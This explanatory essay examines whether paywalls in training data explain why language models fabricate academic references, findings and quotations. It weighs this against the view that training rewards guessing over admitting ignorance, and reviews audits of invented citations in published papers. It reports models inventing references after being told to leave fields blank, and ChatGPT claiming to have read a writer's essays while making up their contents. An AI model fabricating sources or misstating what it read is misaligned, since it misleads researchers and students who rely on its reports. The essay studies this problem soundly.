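# Do paywalls and other gaps in training data explain why language models invent academic content?

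## What models invent, and how they come to produce a reference

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Students and researchers ask them for reading lists, literature reviews and summaries of studies. Some of what they get looks scholarly but is invented, including references to articles that nobody wrote, findings that no study reported, and quotations that do not appear in the work cited as their source. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a general term for output that reads well but is false or unsupported.

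According to the coverage explanation, which is common, developers trained models on text scraped from the open web, paywalls around subscription journals and books kept out much of the scholarly literature, and the models make up what is missing. Its main rival, the guessing explanation, holds that models invent because training rewards plausible text and evaluation rewards answering over admitting ignorance. Judging between the two requires some knowledge of how a model produces a reference and what goes wrong in a bad one.

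### From tokens to a reference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reference is generated the same way as any other text, from left to right: surname, initial, year, title, journal, pages.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) lists web pages, books, academic publications, technical blogs and online discussions as typical sources of this text. In post-training, the developer uses examples of good replies and rewards for preferred ones to turn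 the pretrained model into an assistant. Whatever the model retains of its training text is in the parameters, and it cannot look things up in them as it could in a library.

A model answers closed-book when it relies on its parameters alone. With retrieval, software fetches documents from a search engine or database when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Many chatbots can do either.

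A reference has to get the bibliographic record right. The record is the set of facts that identify a work: authors, title, year, journal or publisher, volume, pages, and often a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to the work online). A paywall blocks access to the full text of an article or book, but the record also appears in the reference list of every paper that cites the work.

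### Three kinds of invented content

A fabricated reference names a work that does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a study of computing education due to appear at a conference in February 2027, reproduces one from a published paper. The reference credits Andrzej Boguslawski and others with "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's large annual meeting. Those proceedings contain no such article, and online searches did not find the title.

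A corrupted reference cites a real work but gets some of the details wrong. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for papers on retrieval, it returned the correct title of a well-known article by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, with the first six authors in the right order. But it gave the wrong journal, dated the article 2023 instead of 2020, and listed the pages as 945–963 instead of 9459–9474.

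Even when a reference is correct, the finding or quotation attributed to it can be false. In a made-up example, a chatbot states that Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that GPT-4 fabricated 55% of its references. The article is real, but it reports 55% for the older GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. A database search is often enough to expose a fabricated reference, but catching a false finding requires reading the article. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant, credits Li and colleagues with building a checking system around the distinction between whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

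These errors may well have different causes. A fabricated or corrupted reference gets bibliographic details wrong, while a false finding misstates a paper's content. That content is often available only in the full text, so on its face a paywall is a more plausible cause of false findings than of made-up titles. Studies, however, have almost entirely counted reference errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses real citations attached to claims that the cited works do not make. It describes this problem as more prevalent and harder to detect, but does not measure it.

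### One fabricated reference, field by field

Niimi's best example is a request to GPT-4.1 for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often, and how much they spent. The request specified the reference format, and the model returned a neatly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist.

| Field | What GPT-4.1 produced | Nearest real source |
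|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 article on emotions and product preferences; none given for the other two |
| Year | 2010 | None |
| Title, opening words | "RFM and CLV: Using" | Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005), "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
| Title, remainder | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None |
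| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal, in which Richard Webber published an article in 2013 |
| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

The invented title matches the real one for the first four words. The real title continues with "iso-value curves", an unusual phrase, while "customer data" is presumably much more likely to follow "using" in marketing prose. The two traceable surnames belong to people who published together, though both have the initial R. and neither wrote the paper on RFM and CLV. The invented numbers are also plausible. The journal reached volume 14 in 2013, so 12 is about right for 2010, and the first article in a volume's first issue often begins on page 1. Each part of the reference is a reasonable continuation of the text before it, and no step in the process checks the complete reference against a list of existing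 papers.

Niimi infers from the resemblances that the model blended several authentic records, but does not trace the computation inside the model. Still, those two surnames are unlikely to have come up together by chance, so some of this literature, or at least references to it, had very likely reached the model.

In Niimi's larger test, the model got details of real papers wrong more often than it invented papers outright. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, without access to outside sources, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi then checked the 100 results by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had received.

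### How the rates have moved

The study most often quoted on this subject is now dated. In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics, from e-cigarettes to the purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. The rate was highest for book chapters, at 70% for both models, though the reviews cited only 33 chapters in all. Fabricated articles were nearly always attributed to real journals.

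Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error. Errors were more common in numerical details than in titles or names. GPT-4 got the title wrong in 3% of cases and an author's name in 6%, but the date in 16% and the volume, issue or pages of articles and chapters in 13%. DOIs, which Walters and Wilder did not score separately, seem to be wrong even more often. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a 2025 experiment with GPT-4o on mental-health topics, the DOI was the field most often wrong in references to real works (36.2%) and the author list the least often (14.9%).

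Rates vary widely in later tests. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on citation tasks in 40 research domains and reports that between 14.23% and 94.93% of references were invented, depending on the model. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic treatment guidelines, reports a rate at the low end of the recent range, with 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) fabricated. However, fewer than half of the references were correct in every field, so many that were not fabricated were still corrupted or incomplete.

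### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in print. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They found 295 papers with at least one non-existent reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of such papers reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings. They regard the total as a lower bound because they manually checked only references that named certain venues and had no match in a database search.

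At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, the detection company GPTZero found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers it examined, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analyses 100 such citations from the same conference and puts the number of papers at 53, about 1% of those accepted. Before publication, the programme chairs of ACL 2026 identified over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature, had human experts confirm each case, and rejected the papers.

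Outside AI research, the number of false references is smaller but growing. Denny and colleagues used automatic matching to narrow 113,588 references in computing-education papers published since 2021 to 464 suspects, then searched for each by hand. Thirty references in 14 papers contained verifiably false information. All 14 papers date from 2025 or 2026, which is consistent with chatbots having produced the references. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of such references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

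Of the 30 references, 13 were fabricated outright and 17 were corrupted, with a real title and false details. All 17 had at least some wrong author names, which Denny and colleagues see as consistent with experiments in which the author field is wrong most often. Their procedure partly guaranteed this result. Among references whose titles matched a paper in their database, they investigated only those whose authors did not match, so they would have missed a reference with a real title, the right authors and an invented year.

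In an audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to the summary in Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues give the largest estimate, 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone. They examined 111 million references in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and projected the trend up to August through to the end of the year. SSRN, which serves the social sciences, law and the humanities, had the highest rate in August, 1.91% of references, against 0.39% at arXiv. The invented references are spread over many papers,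 one or two among dozens of good ones.

### Why these numbers do not line up

The two biomedical figures appear to conflict badly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years of papers from the same archive. The gap probably comes from their different methods. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and they could not find the title either. This misses every fabricated reference without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues count titles that match nothing in any database, with or without an identifier, then subtract the rate of unmatched titles from before chatbots, which they treat as ordinary error. This gives an estimate for the whole archive but does not identify which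 references are invented.

Corrupted references cause most of the remaining confusion. Walters and Wilder accept a work as real if its title and authors roughly match, and treat a wrong journal only as an error. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as invented if a similar paper exists but at least two key details, such as authors and venue, are wrong. Denny and colleagues' wording would count even a real paper with a made-up year as invented. The count therefore varies widely with the rule. Niimi's 100 records contain 17 inventions on a strict rule and up to 85 on a loose one, and the 30 references from computing education fall to 13 if only non-existent titles count.

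Automated counts of invented references are unreliable unless someone checks the results by hand, because they can include many false alarms. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17.0% of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers led to no identifiable work. İlter attributed 78.5% of those failures to garbled text extraction, and only 48 citations, under 1% of the total, looked purely invented. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Each tool flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references as problematic.

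It also matters whether a rate is per paper or per reference. If one reference in a thousand is invented, and papers have 40 references each, about 4% of the papers will contain one.

Only closed-book tests, in which the model cannot search, isolate what it learned in training, and some of the systems studied could search. The researchers who ran the ChatGPT-5 study used the default version of the product, and they warn that browsing conditions differ between their work and earlier studies. Counts of invented references in published papers show how far the problem has spread, but not which system an author used or whether a model was involved at all. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can copy a bad entry from a secondary source, and the *Lancet* audit does not rule out paper mills, businesses that sell bogus manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise from mid-2024,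 about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and suggest that the spread of AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. If they are right, many of the invented references now in print came from systems that could have looked the work up.

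## The paywall explanation, stated premise by premise

### Who gives the explanation

Many libraries now have a help page explaining why a student cannot find an article that ChatGPT recommended. In *What should I do if I can’t find citations generated by ChatGPT?*, a Northern Kentucky University library page last updated in October 2025, Spellman warns that the author and journal may fit the topic while the title, page numbers and dates are fictional. The next sentence gives the coverage explanation in its plainest form: "This is because ChatGPT cannot access scholarly information behind paywalls."

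Other libraries describe the problem in almost the same words but give a different cause or none. Connecticut College credits the original text to the University of Arizona Libraries. Filgo, in *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a 2024 version from Baylor University, describes the false references nearly word for word as Spellman does, but says they occur because ChatGPT "is not connected to web search". MJC Library's *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, from Modesto Junior College, gives no reason. None of the librarians cites a test of the cause.

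Two explanations for false references do not depend on paywalls. McMaster University Library mainly blames word prediction. *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, from the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute library, attributes the false references of late 2022 to 2024 to a chatbot that was built only to produce plausible text and could not search the web. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, compares those early chatbots to a person who cites papers from memory and never checks.

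The explanation also appears in ChatGPT's own output. In January 2023, a contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, found that ChatGPT had given a false source for a study of tweets and citations, and asked it why. The reply blamed "incomplete or outdated" training data and a cutoff in 2021. That reply isn't evidence for or against the explanation, because the model generated it in the same way as the false source. The contributor thought ChatGPT works like a phone's autocomplete.

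Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave a better-informed version in an interview with Hicks (2023) for the *Chronicle of Higher Education* article *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*. Hicks paraphrases her and presents the idea as "one hypothesis", which is that a model can only use the material its developers gave it, that ChatGPT cannot access paywalled articles, and that most scholarly journals are behind a paywall. But Hajishirzi also gave Hicks half of the guessing explanation when she said that a system without an answer will combine what it has according to the patterns it knows, and that the result is sometimes false.

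Josh Nicholson, in a 2025 guest post for The Scholarly Kitchen, writes that language models generally "cannot access research articles beyond abstracts or open-access articles". He argues that a system is only as good as the content it trains on or can interact with, and that the outcome is often "made-up or incomplete content". Nicholson is chief strategy officer of Research Solutions, a company that sells access to research articles, and co-founded Scite, a citation service that the company now owns. He discloses both roles, and his post proposes licensing articles to AI companies through a product like Scite's. He gives no figures on how often models invent things or how much licensing would help.

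### Training, searching and the cutoff date

"Cannot access" can mean that a text is missing from the training data, that a search tool fails to open it when a user asks a question, or that it appeared after the training cutoff, when the developer stopped collecting data. A paywall can cause the first two problems but not the third. An open-access article published last week is too new to be in the training data, but a search tool can still find it. A paywalled article from 2010 may be in the training data even though the search tool cannot open it today.

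Hicks's paraphrase of Hajishirzi conflates these points. It lists the lack of an internet connection, then a training cutoff of September 2021, then paywalled articles, and describes access to those articles as a feature that OpenAI disabled only a week after it rolled out the model. A feature that a company can switch off is part of the running product, so switching it off removes nothing from the training data.

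The evidence about blocked searches mostly concerns errors other than fabricated references. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a review of cross-education, the effect by which training one limb strengthens the other. They used its Deep Research mode, which searches the web before it writes. Of the 62 citations, 52 came from open-access sources, and the expert reviewers complained that founding studies in subscription journals were missing. Morrone and colleagues call the poor referencing "largely an ecosystem constraint", meaning that the tool could not access the literature. But they describe omission, duplication and real papers cited for the wrong claims, and barely mention papers that do not exist.

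Even some of the omissions had other causes. For one finding, Gemini cited a recent review instead of the original experiment, which Hortobágyi and others published in 2011. Morrone and colleagues' reference list gives a PubMed Central number for that experiment, so there is a free copy. They also suspect that the training cutoff limited the literature search to September 2024, but then found two studies from 2025 in one of the review's tables.

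A failed search can lead to invention too. *What you see is all there is*, a 2025 blog post by thecognitivepsychologist, describes how the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her own essays and asked which ones to show an agent. It praised them in detail, and she gradually realised that it had not read some of them and was making up their contents. The essays existed and ChatGPT referred to them correctly, so only the content was false. Search can also go wrong even when nothing blocks access. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a fabricated reference, it said the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it.

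The coverage explanation is a claim about training data, so the argument for it has to hold for closed-book answers, which a model gives without looking anything up. Pages blocked during a search may well explain why a search assistant overlooks subscription journals, but they cannot explain why a chatbot without search made up articles in 2023.

### The argument

None of the public statements sets out the whole argument. Put together from their parts, it runs as follows.

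1. Much of the scholarly literature is behind paywalls.
2. Developers train models on text that is free to read.
3. A model cannot know what it was not trained on.
4. A model that does not know something invents it.

Therefore paywalls explain why models invent academic content.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it is true of full texts and largely false of bibliographic records. Nicholson himself exempts abstracts.

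Premise 2 has to mean that developers train *only* on free text, since training on paywalled text as well would close the gap. The journal article *Reflections on the Potential and Risks of AI for Scientific Article Writing* argues that most scientific articles are under copyright and not free online, and so cannot be used to train ChatGPT. Its evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own training, but that description lists "licensed data" first. The inference also assumes that developers don't use text they lack legal access to. One reader objected under Nicholson's post that nobody should pretend a lack of legal access stops an AI company.

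The difficulty with premise 3 is deciding what counts as having trained on a work. *ChatGPT is an Unreliable Source of Peer-Reviewed Information*, a study of questions that patients ask about hip and knee replacements, could not trace 64% of ChatGPT's sources to any existing publication. The paper infers that ChatGPT must have been trained on the contents of the works it cited accurately. This does not follow, since a model can learn a reference from the bibliographies of other papers without being trained on any of the work's own text.

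Hicks's article gives a good example, in which the *Chronicle* asked ChatGPT for three academic articles on great white sharks. One result was "Great White Sharks: The Biology of Carcharodon carcharias", with Domeier and Nasby-Lucas as authors and "Academic Press: Marine and Freshwater Research" as the journal. Academic Press published a book with that title, but Nicole Nasby-Lucas, a shark researcher, did not write it. ChatGPT produced the exact title, including the Latin name, and the right publisher, so the book's record had almost certainly been in its training data. It then attached the wrong authors and presented the book as an article. Lack of access to the book's text would not explain those mistakes.

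### From not knowing to inventing

Premises 1 to 3 establish, at most, that a model is ignorant of a good deal of scholarship. Premise 4 connects that ignorance to invention. The University of Central Arkansas library states the connection directly, saying that when ChatGPT cannot find a citation, "it makes one up out of the pieces it can find". *An Interdisciplinary Outlook on Large Language Models for Scientific Research* (2023) says that models can produce entirely fictional information when someone asks about things outside their training data. Both sources describe when models invent content, but they don't explain why ignorance should lead to invention.

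Missing knowledge need not lead to false statements. A library catalogue that lacks a book returns no results, and a librarian who has never heard of an article says so. Both have incomplete coverage, but neither invents an article to fill the gap. Something about language models, other than the paywall, turns missing knowledge into false statements, because the paywall would be the same if the model answered "I don't know".

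Premise 4 is still roughly true of many models. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 invented papers despite being told to leave a field empty when unsure. Paul's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* reports a stronger claim from the Red Cross, made in a December 2025 notice after people had come looking for records that did not exist. The organisation warned that generative AI tools "always produce an answer", even when historical sources contain none. "Always" is too strong, since chatbots sometimes decline. But the Red Cross's explanation is that these tools exist to generate content, which has nothing to do with whether records are behind a paywall or missing from the archives altogether.

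Researchers looking for a cause in 2023 did not necessarily think of paywalls either. Walters and Wilder discuss two explanations for fabricated references and reject both, at least in part. One, which they take from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, is that a program that predicts the next word cannot distinguish accurate information from false. They reply that if prediction were the full explanation, every reference should be wrong. This seems mistaken, because prediction will reproduce a reference exactly if training has made each of its tokens very likely given the ones before it. Niimi's finding that references to much-cited papers are more accurate fits this well.

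Sanchez-Ramos and colleagues instead attribute the fabrication to inconsistencies in the vast and varied text from which the models learned. Walters and Wilder answer that Google Scholar also collects messy text but has a far lower rate of fabrication. Their reply works equally well against the coverage explanation, since a search engine can have large gaps without filling them with invented articles.

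A defender of the coverage explanation can accept all of this and treat premise 4 as a fixed fact about language models, just as someone who blames a fire on a dropped match takes the oxygen for granted. That is reasonable as long as nobody can change the model's behaviour. But if developers can train models to abstain, the tendency to guess is as much a cause as the gap in training data, and it may be easier to remove.

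### Three strengths of the claim

People who blame paywalls may be claiming that the gap in training data is the main cause of invention, that it raises the rate, or only that it determines which topics are affected. Each claim implies a different result for a thought experiment in which a developer adds the full text of every paywalled article and book to the pretraining data, keeps the model's size and post-training the same, and asks the same closed-book questions again.

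If the gap is the main cause, closing it would eliminate most of the inventions, and those left would largely concern works published after the cutoff. This is the most natural reading of Spellman's "because", since Spellman gives no other cause. The claim also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that a model retains what it was trained on. If it doesn't, the developer could add every journal and see little change. Some casual evidence also counts against the claim. According to thecognitivepsychologist, ChatGPT no longer invented most of its references by mid-2025, although chatbots still generally reached only open-access articles. If so, most of the improvement came from something other than opening the paywalls. Search is the obvious candidate, so the observation is weaker evidence about answers given without it.

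If the gap only raises the rate of invention, filling it would measurably lower that rate, but the model would still invent content, even about open-access papers already in its training data. Nicholson's "often" fits this version. So does a more careful suggestion in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references from several models. It calls the make-up of the training data the "most direct candidate" for why some models cite so much more accurately than others. The audit found that the models with the fewest false references also favoured open-access works most strongly. It notes that this does not establish causation, because open-access training data may make a model accurate or may only make it cite open-access works more.

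On the weakest claim, adding the missing papers to the training data would change where errors occur but barely change their total. Models would become about as accurate on a field that publishes mostly in subscription journals as on one that posts everything online. For the total to stay level, errors would have to increase elsewhere, perhaps because the parameters can hold only so much and the new facts crowd out old ones. Without that increase, this claim would amount to a small effect on the error rate.

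In the thought experiment, every article the developer adds comes with a reference list, so the additions would also repeat the bibliographic records of millions of other works, many of them already free to read. If fabricated references then became rarer, the cause could be the repeated records rather than the added full texts. A fair test would need a second model that received only the reference lists. If it improved as much as the first, the paywalled texts would have contributed little to the accuracy of references, though they might still help a model report findings and quotations accurately.

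### What each explanation predicts

Obscure open-access papers and famous paywalled papers are the most useful cases, because the two explanations make different predictions about them. An obscure open-access paper is seldom mentioned even though anyone can read it, while a famous paywalled paper's record appears in thousands of bibliographies. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which seems to report the same 100 records as Niimi's test, uses a paper's citation count to estimate how often its record recurs in the training data. According to the guessing explanation, a model has less need to guess when a record recurs often, whether or not the paper is paywalled.

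A defender could reply that coverage includes records, so a famous paywalled paper counts as well covered. This keeps the prediction, but paywalls don't hide records, so they would no longer explain the invented content. The table therefore uses the main-cause form of the coverage explanation, in which access to the full text is what matters.

The effect of rewards is harder to interpret. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* gives post-training as a second possible cause of the differences between models. A model tuned to be helpful may supply plausible references without good grounds, while a cautious one may decline or cite less. A model that abstains more will produce fewer false references simply because it produces fewer references, so a test must also count the correct ones it withholds.

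| Case | Coverage explanation | Guessing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure open-access papers | Few inventions, because the text was free to train on | Many inventions, because the training data seldom repeat the record |
| Famous paywalled papers | Many inventions, because the full text is missing | Mostly correct references; more errors about details found only in the full text |
| Models trained on more scholarship | Far fewer inventions as the gap closes | Fewer inventions about works that the new text mentions often; guessing continues elsewhere |
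| Models rewarded for abstention, with the same training text | Little change, because the gap remains | Fewer inventions and more blanks, including some where the model could have answered correctly |

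## How much scholarship the training data contain

Training data can include an article's bibliographic record, abstract or full text, and premises 1 and 2 of the coverage explanation need a separate test at each of these levels.

### How much of the literature is free to read

Publishers and librarians sort open access by colour. Gold means the publisher makes the final version free immediately, green means a free copy is in a repository, such as a university archive, and bronze means the work is free on the publisher's site without a clear open licence. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of publishers, counts 4.2 million journal articles, reviews and conference papers for 2025, 44% of them gold. The total open share is higher because it also includes green and bronze works, which STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)* counts separately.

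But a model trains on the accumulated literature, which is less open than last year's output. *Discoverability matters* (2026), a study of the research that patents cite, classifies all the research articles in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly works, by access status. In each broad field, between 66% and 75% are closed. In health, 69.3% of 40.4 million articles are closed. More of the articles in the physical sciences are closed, while the social sciences have more free copies in repositories and more journals that charge neither readers nor authors.

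Open-access shares are similar in Web of Science, a more selective index. Of its papers from 2009 to 2024, 17.0% were gold, 8.1% green, and 5.2% hybrid (open articles in subscription journals), according to *Funders open access mandates* (2026). All such counts may somewhat overstate the closed share, because databases miss free copies. When OpenAlex checked a sample by hand, it found that 25% of all works with a Crossref DOI were gold.

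Open access is also growing at different speeds across fields. STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* reports that over ten years the gold open-access share grew by 33% in the social sciences and humanities and by 26% in science, technology and medicine, which produce 90% of the articles.

So premise 1 is true of full text. Most of the existing literature in every broad field is probably closed, and the closed share differs by less than ten percentage points between fields in OpenAlex.

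### Bibliographic records are public

Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a non-profit. For each work they deposit a title, authors, a date and often the reference list, whether or not the work is free to read. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) showed 186.1 million records on 25 July 2026, including 125.3 million for journals. Anyone can search these records or download nearly 180 million of them in a single file. According to Crossref's *Retrieve metadata*, most of the material consists of facts, which nobody can copyright, but publishers or authors keep the rights to abstracts.

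Three other databases make records available in much the same way. OpenAlex covers over 250 million works (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026, *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*). PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine, and Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers all fields. All three list paywalled works alongside free ones, so a paywall does not hide a paper's existence, authorship or place of publication.

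Open papers also repeat the bibliographic details of closed ones in their references. Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *SciLaD*, gathered 35.3 million open publications and extracted their references. They found 109 million cited works and 1.51 billion links between those works and the sentences that cite them, an average of about 14 mentions per work. A few works have thousands of citations, while many have one or two. Because most of the literature is closed, a large share of the cited works must be behind paywalls.

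However, a record in an open database is not necessarily in a training set. Developers want running text, and databases export their records as structured files. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikidata, an open database of facts with 100 million items, has hardly been used to train language models, partly because its files suit data exchange better than training. The same may well be true of Crossref's files, though nobody outside the companies that train the models can check.

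Training data can lack reference lists too. Touvron and colleagues say in *LLaMA* (2023) that they trained Meta's first model of that name on arXiv papers after removing the bibliography and everything before the first section, including the paper's own title and authors. Foppiano and colleagues seem to have done something similar. Their plain-text version keeps the short citations in sentences, such as a name and year, but moves the bibliographic data to a separate index. A model can therefore be trained on a paper's full text without any of its complete references.

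Developers remove reference lists from some papers when they clean their training data, which affects open papers as much as closed ones. This gap may matter more for fabricated references than any paywall. Bibliographic records still reach the training data by other routes, such as publishers' web pages, online bibliographies and papers whose reference lists nobody removed.

### Abstracts, and the publishers that withdrew them

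Publishers usually show the abstract of a paywalled article on its web page. But open databases lack abstracts for some of their records, and some of the largest publishers have been withdrawing their abstracts from them.

In October 2024, Crossref had abstracts for 52% of journal articles from 2022 to 2024, and OpenAlex had them for 83%, according to Kramer's *More open abstracts?* (2024). Crossref has only the abstracts that publishers deposit, and a study by van Eck and Waltman, cited in *OpenAlex* (2025), found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited none in 2023 and 2024. Other large publishers do deposit abstracts. Wiley began in August 2023 and had opened 77% of its current abstracts by the end of the year, according to Crossref's *I4OA hall of fame 2023 edition*. OpenAlex fills many of the gaps by taking abstracts from PubMed and crawling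 publishers' websites.

In November 2022, OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that were not open access. Two years later it did the same for Elsevier, apparently at the publisher's prompting. Before that, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. Kramer expected it to lose about 1.1 million abstracts of recent closed Elsevier articles and up to 11.5 million across all years. By September 2025, coverage of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024 had fallen to 22.5%, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025) of an article by Aaron Tay. Kramer found 48% coverage for Springer Nature in October 2024.

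These withdrawals cannot explain the fabricated references of 2023, because both came after the early ChatGPT models' training cutoff. OpenAlex also releases its data for unrestricted use, so anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep the abstracts. The abstracts also remained on the publishers' own web pages, where a crawler could still find them. Library Learning Space notes that scraping those pages is less efficient and that publishers may block it in future. The withdrawals may therefore affect newer models, but they more directly affect search tools that depend on OpenAlex.

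A database can also lack the abstract of a paper that is free to read. In *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Czuma (2026) searched four databases for the abstracts of 4,000 randomly sampled open-access biomedical papers from 2024. PubMed and OpenAlex each had over 99% of them, Semantic Scholar had 98.3%, and Crossref had only 75.4%. Crossref had no abstracts for the 360 Elsevier papers in the sample. PubMed had nearly all of the abstracts that Crossref lacked.

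*Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) found that 45.5% of all works in the May 2024 edition of OpenAlex lacked an English abstract. That count includes works in other languages, as well as items such as advertisements and tables of contents that never had an abstract. A fairer comparison comes from a study of 16.8 million papers, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which OpenAlex had abstracts for 87%, against over 92% in the subscription databases Web of Science and Scopus.

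Some abstracts are also wrong. Kim and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 abstracts in OpenAlex and judged 12% faulty. The model's classifications matched human ones in 96% of 1,000 cases. Some of the faulty abstracts contained only the conclusion, and others were cookie banners, navigation menus or file information from a repository. The share of faulty abstracts was 20.5% for articles published before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 onwards. Training on such an entry would give a model the record of a real paper alongside text with little or no information about it.

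At this level, premise 2 is only partly true. Most modern articles have an abstract that a developer could obtain without a subscription. An abstract usually states the main finding but leaves out the details of the method, secondary results and the text of the discussion.

### Free full text in open training sets

Some developers and research groups publish their training data, and these collections contain a good deal of scholarship. One example is the Pile, an English dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. According to Gao and colleagues' paper on the dataset, articles from PubMed Central make up about 14% of the training mix and articles from arXiv about 9%. Another 3% consists of PubMed abstracts, including those of paywalled articles.

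Most entries in S2ORC, a collection from the Allen Institute for AI, are records and abstracts. The original release, by Lo and colleagues (2020), included full text for only 8.1 million articles, though Langlais and colleagues describe S2ORC as a collection of 81.1 million articles.

Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus, a dataset of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. For its science section, they searched OpenAlex for works under three permissive licences and followed the links to the originals, mostly PDFs. This method leaves out open-access papers under stricter licences, such as those that forbid commercial use.

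| Collection | Scholarly content | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | arXiv and PubMed Central articles; PubMed abstracts | Full text mainly from a few archives |
| S2ORC (2020) | 81.1 million entries, 8.1 million with full text | No full text for nine entries in ten |
| Common Corpus (2025) | Works in OpenAlex under three permissive licences | Omits free papers with stricter or unclear licences |
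| SciLaD (2025) | 35.3 million open publications; 11.0 million in the filtered English version | Omits papers that failed to download or did not pass the filters |

SciLaD shows how much free literature can be lost when building a training set. Foppiano and colleagues started with 37.5 million entries from June 2023 that linked to a full-text PDF in Unpaywall, an index of free copies of scholarly works. Nearly 6 million failed to download because of incomplete addresses, intermediate web pages and similar obstacles. The researchers note that large publishers often restrict automated access even to open papers. They then added articles from arXiv, PubMed Central and the publisher PLOS. About 20 million of the resulting publications were in English, and quality filters and the removal of duplicates cut that number roughly in half.

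A cautious developer who used only documents clearly licensed for reuse would have even fewer. Foppiano and colleagues could identify only 32.4% of the open documents they harvested as reusable, and 54% had no identifiable licence.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, go further and say that no public collection of English full texts across all of science is suitable for text processing. SciLaD makes that claim hard to accept as stated, but their objection is mainly to quality, because PDFs from many publishers contain page furniture and watermarks that are hard to remove. They used 1.25 million articles from a single publisher, MDPI, because it supplies clean files.

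General web crawls capture still less full text. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 most common domains in FineWeb, a large set of filtered web pages, and found that the two shared less than 2% of pages. They explain that they had collected PDFs, while ordinary crawls mostly collect web pages, which often contain only the abstract of a scientific paper. If so, a model trained mainly on crawled pages may have seen no more of many open-access papers than of paywalled ones.

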